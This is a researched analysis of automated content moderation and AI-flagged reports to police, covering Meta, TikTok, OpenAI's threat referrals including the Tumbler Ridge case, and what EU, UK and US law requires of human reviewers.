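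Meta is in a good position to separate these explanations because it is introducing the systems gradually, with some languages and policy areas switching earlier than others. If it measured errors in all of them every month, using the same panel and the same definition of an error, it could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. It could also keep staffing constant in some areas while the model changed. An outside auditor could do the same with Meta's data.

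### Do people still decide the appeals?

Meta kept appeals against disabled accounts on its list of decisions for people to make, but users and journalists describe automated reviews. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. The German newspaper taz, in *Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen*, writes that Meta itself says it checks appeals automatically.

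The two accounts are compatible if software handles the first round and people decide only the appeals that remain. Infobae describes Meta's commitment as covering the *final* decision on these appeals. The share of appeals that reaches a person then matters. Suppose 10,000 users appeal, software rejects 9,000 of the appeals and a person decides the other 1,000. Meta could truthfully say that people make the final decisions on appeals that reach them, but nine in ten of these users would get no human review.

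Axadle, a news outlet with its own complaint against Facebook, relays a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, an English teacher with nearly a million followers. She lost her accounts for alleged fraud and deception, which she denied, and Meta rejected her appeal. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for more transparency and human review of such appeals. It is unclear whether a person or an automated system rejected Hanson's appeal, or whether Meta had evidence against her that it didn't share.

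Users also commonly complained about wrongful bans before the March announcement. MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans* reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about having their accounts banned and being unable to appeal or speak to anyone at Meta. Meta refused to comment on the general problem, but it often lifted a ban after the BBC asked about it. Some of these users probably had a good case that nobody had properly reviewed before.

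### What the censorship counts measure

The most widely quoted figures on Meta from outside the company come from Repro Uncensored, a group that records restrictions on accounts about reproductive health, LGBTQ+ people and related causes. In November, some news reports compared 210 cases on Meta in 2025 with 657 in the first half of 2026.

The figure of 657 probably covers all platforms, not only Meta's. Infobae, which relies on other sites' descriptions of the group's report, gives 657 incidents across all platforms in 44 countries, 514 of them on Meta's. On those figures, the comparison is between 210 in a year and 514 in six months, which is still an almost fivefold rise in the monthly rate.

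Some of this increase may come from a broader definition. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations accounts* describes the 210 cases as "account removals and severe restrictions". According to taz, the 2026 cases also include removed posts and shadowbanning, where a platform shows an account to fewer people without telling its owner. CIVICUS Lens' *Fundamental rights are not optional for technology companies* (2026) says the group has documented "thousands" of cases, but the published counts from 2024 to mid-2026 (81, 210 and 657) add up to 948.

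The group's count also depends on how it collects cases. People who have lost an account can report it on the group's website, and the group then tries to get it back through publicity and its contacts, as OKO.press' *Meta kontra prawa reprodukcyjne. W tydzień z Facebooka zniknęło pięć organizacji pro-choice* explains. Each success gives more people a reason to report, so the count could rise even if Meta restricted as many accounts as before. The count also omits everyone who has never heard of the group.

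A documented case also doesn't prove that Meta made a mistake or that a model made the decision. Some accounts may have broken a rule, and hostile users may have set off some of the restrictions. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* describes a hostile campaign of this kind against activists and civic platforms.

Clusters of cases are harder to dismiss than single cases. Over a few days in July 2026, Facebook blocked the pages of five Polish organisations that work on abortion rights. Martha Dimitratou, the director of Repro Uncensored, told taz that waves of restrictions often follow a trigger such as the word "clitoris". A single bad rule or an overconfident model would produce this pattern, because it would treat all similar accounts alike. A deliberate policy would also produce it, as would opponents reporting all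 five pages in the same week.

Dimitratou accepts that a first suspension may be an error, but she sees intent when the platform refuses to restore the account on appeal. This happened to two German creators with about 390,000 and 820,000 followers. Meta later restored both accounts after public pressure, and it denies targeting particular groups. Dimitratou's argument is weaker if software also decides the appeal, because a model that misclassifies a post about anatomy will probably do so again. The refusal would then show that the appeal was useless as a check, but it would be no better evidence of Meta's intentions than the original suspension.

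Repro Uncensored knew of an appeal in 296 cases but had a documented reply for only 98 of them, and it isn't known whether a person sent those replies. Platforms also handled appeals poorly before the switch to LLMs. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes 3,520 cases that 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, collected between 2021 and 2025. 7amleh submitted 2,828 appeals for users and received no response to nearly half. Only 32.5% of its cases involved an identifiable policy violation. Both groups collected complaints, not random samples, so neither dataset can give us an error rate or show whether it changed in March 2026.

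### TikTok and other platforms

TikTok has come closer to fully automating removals than Meta has publicly claimed to. In the second quarter of 2026, it removed about 188.3 million videos, or 0.4% of those published. Automated systems made 97.4% of the removals, the highest share so far. allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya* adds that the company reinstated 6.3 million videos after appeals.

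That is about 33 reinstated videos per 1,000 removals, against 14 at YouTube in the spring of 2020. A platform that makes appeals easier will reinstate more videos even with the same error rate, so the difference doesn't show that TikTok's software is less accurate. But assuming that most of the appeals concerned videos removed in the same quarter, human reviewers can't have made all the mistakes. They removed only about 5 million videos, so even if every one of those removals had been wrong, at least 1.3 million of the reinstated videos would have been removed by software.

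We can't tell from the figures what the 97.4% replaced. If TikTok's software took over easy removals that people used to confirm with one click, users may have noticed little difference. To find out, we would need TikTok to publish separate reinstatement and appeal rates for automated and human removals.

Appeals Centre Europe, which hears users' disputes with platforms, often disagreed with other companies' decisions as well as Meta's. Between October 2025 and September 2026, it disagreed with YouTube in 93% of the cases it could examine, with TikTok in 77%, with Instagram in 75% and with Facebook in 67%, according to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*. These cases include posts that a platform wrongly left up as well as wrongful removals. Users chose which decisions to dispute, so the percentages provide little evidence about ordinary decisions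 or about whether a person or a model made them.

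## When should an automated flag lead to a report to the authorities?

A company can restore a post or an account after a mistake, but it can't take back a report to the police. By the time it realises its error, officers may have searched the user's home and taken every phone and computer in it. If the company doesn't report a real case, though, a child may go on being abused, or someone may die.

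Comparing the expected harm of reporting with that of not reporting shows why this threshold is so hard to set. Let *a* be the harm of reporting an innocent person, *b* the harm of failing to report a real case, and *p* the probability that the case is real after a reviewer has looked at it. Reporting has the lower expected harm when *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a murder plot is 99 times as bad as a false report, the threshold is 1%, and of every 100 people reported at that probability, 99 would be innocent.

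Companies report images of child abuse much more readily than threats of violence. They report the images in very large numbers, sometimes without any employee opening the file. OpenAI reports threats of violence only a few hundred times a quarter, after human review.

### Known images and new ones

Companies find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by hash matching. An exact match is strong evidence, because two different files almost never produce the same hash. The error rate is harder to know for a system that also accepts near-copies. *United States v. Wilson*, a page by the US privacy group EPIC about its brief in a criminal case, objects that Google reports matches automatically without evidence that its proprietary algorithm finds only images Google employees have already seen.

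Hash matching can't find a photo nobody has judged before, so companies also use classifiers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced one that looks for visual signs of abuse and gives reviewers a score. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), it flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while detecting the same number of abusive ones, and its flags were twice as likely to be correct. The second result follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes precision 1.9 times as high. Precision could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 96%, and in the first case nine reports in ten would be false if nobody checked the flags.

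A classifier also can't detect why someone took a picture. In August 2022, the New York Times described a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a swollen groin. A nurse had asked the family to send photographs before a video consultation. His phone backed the photos up to Google, which flagged them, disabled his account and reported him. The police obtained his data from Google with a warrant and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

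Human review didn't prevent this mistake. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. Only the family and the clinic knew that a nurse had asked for the pictures. A platform that is unsure about a joke can ask the user what they meant, but asking about suspected abuse would warn a real abuser to destroy the evidence. That is a reason to let the police make the first inquiry. But once the police had cleared the father, Google had no evidence left to protect and could have reconsidered the ban.

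### From the company to the police

US law requires a company that becomes aware of apparent CSAM on its service to report it, but the company doesn't have to search for it. The report goes to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI says in its account of its early 2025 reports that they may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement.

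Meta sent over 2.6 million of these reports from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 20 a minute. Over 2 million concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared. About 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for sexual images or trying to meet one. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

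The number of suspects is smaller than the number of reports. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports.

In 2025 and 2026, US investigators complained that many automated tips were unusable. Even a tip that correctly identifies an illegal image is little help if it doesn't give the police enough information to find the person who uploaded it. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for reporting standards that would make tips easier to act on and reduce the burden on investigators.

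Poor tips can also delay work on good ones. Meta's 660,000 reports about interactions include cases where a child seems to be in imminent danger, and officers get to those later when they first spend time on tips that lead nowhere. Companies that fear the consequences of missing a case have a reason to report whenever they are in doubt, since NCMEC and the police do most of the sorting.

### Why it matters whether an employee looked

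Some tips are hard to use because nobody at the company opened the file. In June 2015, Google's software matched four images attached to emails in the account of a man named Wilson, then generated a report and sent it to NCMEC with the images. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), nobody at Google had viewed the images, and NCMEC forwarded them unopened to investigators in San Diego. An officer there opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

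The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they need a warrant to go further. In the case described in EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Says Warrantless Search of Google Files Automatically Reported to Police* (2021), the trial court found that the officer hadn't gone further, because there was a "virtual certainty" that a Google employee had already classified identical images.

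The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and vacated Wilson's conviction. The officer was the first person in the chain to look at the files, and he learned what they showed only by opening them. The court also found too little evidence that the images were exact duplicates of ones an employee had already viewed. Even if they were, the employee had viewed someone else's copy. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so that viewing did not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own files.

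The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020), by contrast, allowed officers to open hash-matched files without a warrant. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit sided with the Ninth on the private search question. It reasoned that opening the file reveals exactly what the image depicts, whereas Google's search had revealed only its hash value. But it upheld the conviction because the police had acted in good faith.

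An employee's review of a file can therefore matter in court even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Wilson's files were equally likely to be abuse images whether or not anyone at Google opened them. But if an employee had opened them, the officer could have done so too without a warrant. If no employee has opened the files, police in the Ninth and Second Circuits need a warrant to do so.

But if reviewers had to open every match, they would lose much of the relief that automation gives them. Meta's 2 million reports about shared images would take about 5,600 hours to check at ten seconds each, assuming one image per report. A dozen full-time reviewers could do it, but each would see nearly 3,000 images of child abuse a day. Meta has promised that people will keep a key role in reports to law enforcement, but it would be hard to keep that promise by having them open every known image.

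For exact copies, it seems better to let the police apply for warrants, ideally with a standard form that explains how the match works. A warrant takes time, but it brings in a judge. Near-copy matches and classifier flags are more likely to be wrong, so someone at the company should look at those before reporting them, whatever the courts require.

### Threats made to a chatbot

A violent message can't be checked against a list of known crimes. The same words can come from someone who intends violence or from someone who is writing a thriller, venting about an ex or asking about an attack in the news.

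OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that when it detects ChatGPT users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team trained on its usage policies, which can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

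OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives more detail. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag activity. Trained staff then review the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation that assesses risk with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when the risk to others is "imminent and credible", which is a firmer commitment than the previous year's statement that it "may" do so.

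In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages escalated to plans to kill his former girlfriend. He described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. According to 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), which relays reporting by the Palm Beach Post, automated systems flagged the conversations, OpenAI's reviewers examined them, and the company reported him to the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the local sheriff's office about six days before his arrest on 29 May. Detectives compared them with texts he had sent the woman and found the same pattern of behaviour. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

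The police could check the messages against other evidence, which OpenAI could not. The texts supported the threat. However, he had told ChatGPT that he'd bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, while 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that his lawyer said he owned no guns.

According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), an officer noted that the records also included only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The lawyer of a Brazilian farmer makes the same complaint. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI reported the farmer to the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. He is accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and then had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he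 is guilty.

The missing replies could change what a message means. "I'd wait until he was asleep" reads differently if the chatbot had just asked what the villain of a story would do next. OpenAI's reviewers assess messages in context, so it makes little sense for the police to receive the messages without it.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. Six of the victims died at a secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police.

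O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers to check for a violation and decide whether to refer it to the authorities. OpenAI did not identify "credible and imminent planning", so it banned the account but did not refer it. The ban didn't stop her from using ChatGPT, because she had a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the police released her name.

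Lawsuits against OpenAI give a different account of what happened inside the company. In September 2026, British Columbia alleged that the reviewers had judged the threat credible and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leaders had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Victims' families had sued in April, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims* (2026) quotes their claim that staff had identified a "credible and specific threat of gun violence".

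Outsiders can't check these allegations against the messages. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that OpenAI withheld the chats from the province, although it gave them to the police after the attack. In both versions of events, the classifier found the right account. If the allegations are true, the reviewers also did their jobs, and better review would have changed nothing unless they also had more authority. If O'Leary's version is complete, the criteria were probably too strict.

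O'Leary's letter sets out what has changed since June 2025. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. The criteria allow for a user who poses a risk without discussing a target, a method and a time. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so some of these changes came before the attack.

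O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria. This is easy to believe, since the account's owner went on to kill eight people, but it would be more informative to know how many other accounts banned that summer would now be referred. The minister, Evan Solomon, was also unconvinced, and complained in BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* that he hadn't yet seen a detailed plan. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

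OpenAI's criteria still include the word "imminent", which is odd given this case. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so it may not have been imminent in June 2025. To catch similar cases, a standard would have to cover people who are dangerous but not about to act.

### How low should the threshold be?

The main argument for a low threshold is that the police can find out things a company can't. A company has the conversation and some account details, while the police can talk to the person being threatened, check for weapons and see whether anyone else has complained. A visit may be enough to establish that a threat is empty, so the company doesn't need to be sure before it passes the case on.

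A company also gets very little feedback on cases it doesn't report, which is another instance of the selective-labels problem. If it bans 1,000 users for violent messages and refers 50 to the police, the police can tell it what they found about those 50 users. It will hear about any of the other 950 only if that person commits a crime that makes the news.

Real attackers are extremely rare among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, so even a very accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát* (2026), the families' lawyers claim that OpenAI kept quiet because reporting one such case would have meant reporting thousands. They present this as a selfish motive, but if thousands of accounts really did look the same in June 2025, the company had no good way to tell which of them was dangerous.

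Too many reports could also make the police less effective. In this invented example, ten users in a year are planning an attack, and the police can investigate 1,000 reports properly.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Users reported | 200 | 4,000 |
| Real plotters among them | 6 | 9 |
| Reports investigated | 200 | 1,000 |
| Real plotters investigated, if police choose at random | 6 | 2 or 3 |

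The loose threshold catches more of the plotters, but the police investigate fewer of them. It would be better only if the quarter of reports that the police chose to investigate contained more than two-thirds of the real plotters. The police might choose that well if each report included the whole conversation and the reviewers' reasons.

Limited police capacity also raises the threshold for reporting, because a report is useful only if it prevents the harm. If it does so with probability *q*, the threshold becomes *a*/(*a* + *qb*). In the opening example, where a missed plot was 99 times as bad as a false report, a *q* of 20% raises the threshold from 1% to about 5%.

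OpenAI made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, so its looser criteria haven't produced thousands of reports so far. Rijo points out that the company doesn't give the number for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to an arrest. OpenAI describes the referrals as "making a positive difference", but without those details outsiders can't tell whether it reports too many people or too few.

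Privacy is another reason for caution. Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism that the reaction was furious when OpenAI disclosed its referral policy in 2025. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether the company scans every conversation, including those of paying users, and whether it informs the police where the user lives or where OpenAI is based. A false report also harms people other than the one it names, because someone who reads about it may stop confiding in a chatbot about violent thoughts, and the chatbot could then no longer advise them to seek help.

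British Columbia's complaint challenges the privacy defence in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI already had the shooter's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. The policy did not settle whether the evidence was strong enough to justify a report.

People in crisis could suffer most from a low threshold. An armed officer at the door can be dangerous for someone who is suicidal or delusional, and that person may have told the chatbot because they couldn't face telling anyone else. OpenAI's exemption for self-harm reflects these concerns, but self-harm is hard to separate from threats to others. The man in Florida planned to kill himself after killing his former girlfriend. When a conversation contains both threats, reviewers could mention the suicide risk in their report so that the police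 can bring someone with mental-health training.

A platform can take milder steps on evidence well below the threshold for a referral, because a mistaken account pause does far less harm than a mistaken police visit. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such chats. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts since July if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

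A ban may stop a dangerous user from getting help with a plan, or it may just move them to a second account or another chatbot, where the company that spotted the danger can't follow what they do next. When a company bans someone because it fears they will hurt people, a second reviewer should consider a referral to the authorities before closing the case. If the reviewers decide against it, they should record why.

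## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

OpenAI decides for itself when a reviewer reads a violent conversation and what that reviewer may do about it. A platform has less freedom when it removes a post or closes an account in the EU. The three relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the use of personal data, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, and the AI Act. Lawmakers wrote only the DSA mainly for moderation, and each law has a different test for when a person must take part.

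### A right not to be judged by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

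A company may leave such a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The regulation lists these rights for decisions based on a contract or consent, and the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must include them too.

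Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Otherwise, the company must qualify for one of the exceptions and have a person review the decision afterwards for anyone who asks.

A stricter rule covers decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's religion, health, political opinions or sexual orientation. To automate these decisions, the company needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Posts often contain such information, so automatically removing a post because of how its author describes her sexuality may well fall under this rule.

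In the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman's loan application. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender a score for how likely she was to repay. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it had decided nothing, because the lender had refused the loan.

The Court disagreed. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If lenders draw "strongly" on a score in this way, calculating it is already a decision. Otherwise the applicant would be unable to get an explanation, since the agency would owe her none and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how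 lenders behave. If lenders often ignored the score, the answer might be different.

The same reasoning could apply to moderation. Suppose an outside company scores posts for hate speech, and a platform's reviewers confirm 99% of the removals it recommends. The score could then count as the decision, even though a person approved each removal. If the platform runs the model itself, no third party is involved, and the question is whether its reviewers took a real part in the decision.

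A court can't answer that question from agreement rates and has to look at what the reviewers did. If the model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 posts, careful reviewers who catch 80 of its mistakes and make none of their own agree with it 99.2% of the time, while reviewers who click without reading agree 100% of the time.

### Why Uber's reviewers didn't count

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to permanently close their accounts for fraud.

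BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes a process that appeared sound on paper. Software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to analyse facts besides the software's findings.

For three of the drivers, the court still found that the decision was solely automated. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. The review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in Fountain Court (2023), a note by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver before making the final decision. The lower court had accepted Uber's account of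 its reviewers.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

To satisfy Article 22, a platform needs evidence that its reviewers follow its protocol. Adding a second reviewer or writing a good protocol isn't enough. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises EU regulators' guidelines, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A moderator who has both on paper, but has only ten seconds per case, a "confirm" button and no contact with the user, is in much the same position as Uber's risk team.

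The drivers also wanted to know how the algorithms worked. Those who sued Ola, for example, asked about its fraud score, its profile of their earnings and its allocation of rides. The court granted most of these requests. It required the companies to disclose the main factors and their weights in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola couldn't withhold everything as a trade secret. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay a penalty of €584,000 for failing to comply, according to Eurofound (2023), the EU's agency for research on working conditions.

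Metikoš objects that the court limited this right to decisions made by software alone. Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain its model, even if the model strongly influenced the reviewer.

The Dutch data protection authority has since imposed a much larger fine, of €824,990,000, on Uber, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, its French counterpart. Uber had suspended drivers automatically when it suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently deactivated others over low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The case began with a complaint in 2020, six years before the decision.

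The Dutch regulator treated even temporary suspensions as significant because drivers can't earn money while their accounts are blocked. The same reasoning should apply to people who earn a living from a social media account, such as the English teacher with nearly a million followers whose accounts Meta closed. A platform that pauses such an account until someone can review it may already have made a decision under Article 22. Deleting one comment by a casual user probably has too small an effect to count as significant.

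Courts have applied the article to moderation too. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in favour of Danny Mekić, a Dutch user of X, after the platform automatically made his account harder to find. The court found that this had affected him significantly, partly because he used the account for his work.

### When can software remove a post?

The DSA allows a platform's first decision to be fully automated, even when it removes a post or closes an account, but the platform has to disclose its use of automation and give the user a way to complain. The table also includes the rules for copyright and news media, which are in separate EU laws.

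| Step | Must a person take part? | What the platform has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for violations | No | Describe its automated tools and human review in its terms |
| Removing a post or closing an account | Not under the DSA, but possibly under the GDPR | Give reasons, and state whether software detected the content or made the decision |
| Responding to a report of illegal content | No | Tell the person who reported it about the decision and any use of automation |
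| Deciding a complaint about any of these decisions | Yes | Give a reasoned decision that software hasn't made alone |
| Deciding a complaint about a copyright removal | Yes | Provide human review |
| Restricting a news outlet on a very large platform | Not explicitly | Usually give reasons and 24 hours to reply before acting |

Small companies don't have to run the DSA's complaint system. On other platforms, users can complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision.

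A removal that is lawful under the DSA can still break the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), a consultation draft, treat the DSA as adding to data protection law rather than creating an exception to it. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025), the draft advises platforms to avoid automated decisions with legal effects when they search for illegal content on their own initiative. A platform could argue that closing an account is necessary for its contract with the user, or that the DSA authorises automated decisions by regulating them, but either way it would have to provide human intervention if the user requested it.

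The guidelines also leave open whether showing people particular content through a recommender system could count as a decision under Article 22, particularly if the consequences are serious. That could matter for demotion, since a small business whose posts reach nobody may lose as much as one whose posts are removed.

### Must a person read every complaint?

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. In the EU, Meta may still use software to sort appeals and suggest answers.

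The law is less clear about how much the staff have to do. The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that staff don't have to read every complaint. They rely on a recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, which requires complaint-handling *systems* to be subject to human review where platforms use automation. In their view, experts could supervise the system as a whole by studying representative samples of its decisions.

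The article's wording fits this argument less well. In the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, both requirements apply to "the decisions" on complaints. Suppose software rejects 9,000 of 10,000 complaints, staff check 200 of those rejections, and a person decides the other 1,000 complaints. The platform may learn a great deal about its software from the 200 checks, but it is hard to see how a person took part in the other 8,800 rejections.

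Griffin and Stallman also doubt, on practical grounds, that any realistic workforce could review every contested decision. They report that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. But few people complain. If users contested 3% of the video removals, about the rate at YouTube in 2020, and 1% of the comment removals, reviewers would face 270,000 video complaints and 11.6 million comment complaints. At five minutes per video and one minute per comment, the reviews would take about 216,000 hours, or some 450 full-time reviewers over the three months. YouTube could afford that. The cost could be higher, because more people would probably complain if they expected a person to answer and a minute may be too short for a difficult comment, but it isn't obviously prohibitive.

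Their concern about quality is stronger. Overworked reviewers tend to confirm what the software suggests, so a duty to look at everything could produce millions of worthless reviews. They propose matching the depth of review to what is at stake. Hiding a comment deserves less attention than cutting off all access to a platform, where the affected person should generally be able to talk to a human, with possible exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts.

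This compromise also makes sense under the GDPR. Users who suffer serious effects from an automated decision have an individual right to human intervention, and checking a sample of other people's cases wouldn't satisfy that right. If deleting a comment has no serious effect on the user, only the DSA applies, and courts may accept a lighter form of supervision.

### The law that names automation bias

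Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the job. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

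These requirements are sensible, but overseers can be aware of automation bias and still succumb to it. A warning about it only partly helped the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Flying in pairs didn't help them much either, but two people who verify a match separately should do better if neither sees the other's answer. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of the system's errors that overseers must catch.

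Ordinary content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it. The European Parliament wanted to add the recommender systems of the largest social networks, but lawmakers dropped this from the final text. The European Commission can extend the list.

Some software that manages moderators counts as high-risk, because the list of high-risk systems includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. An AI system that rates reviewers on speed and accuracy may therefore need human oversight under Article 14, even though the model whose suggestions they check doesn't.

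The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

### Britain relaxes the rule

The UK kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Under the new rules, companies no longer have to meet one of the three exceptions to make most automated decisions. They must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions, similar to the old ones, still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive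 data.

A UK platform can therefore let software close an account more easily than an EU platform can, as long as a person is available afterwards. But posts often contain sensitive data, which narrows the difference.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement. These could give platforms more certainty, but ministers could set the standard low.

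The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives more practical criteria in its guidance on AI, first written under the old law. Reviewers shouldn't routinely apply the system's recommendation. They have to weigh it against all the available information, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to decide against it. In separate guidance on content moderation, published in 2024, the ICO recognises that an automated decision can affect users significantly, for instance if they rely on the service for income.

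The criteria are close to those that EU regulators use. Under both, a manager can easily show that a reviewer has authority and training, but it is much harder to show that the reviewer weighed the evidence in a particular case. The time spent on the case helps show only whether the reviewer could have done so, since eight seconds, for example, is too short to weigh a ten-minute video.

### Does US law require a reviewer?

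In the US, no federal law gives users a general right to have a person review a platform's moderation decision. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up, whether the decision was human or automated.

The Constitution also limits what states can demand. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted moderation and required platforms to explain removals. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts in a feed under its own rules.

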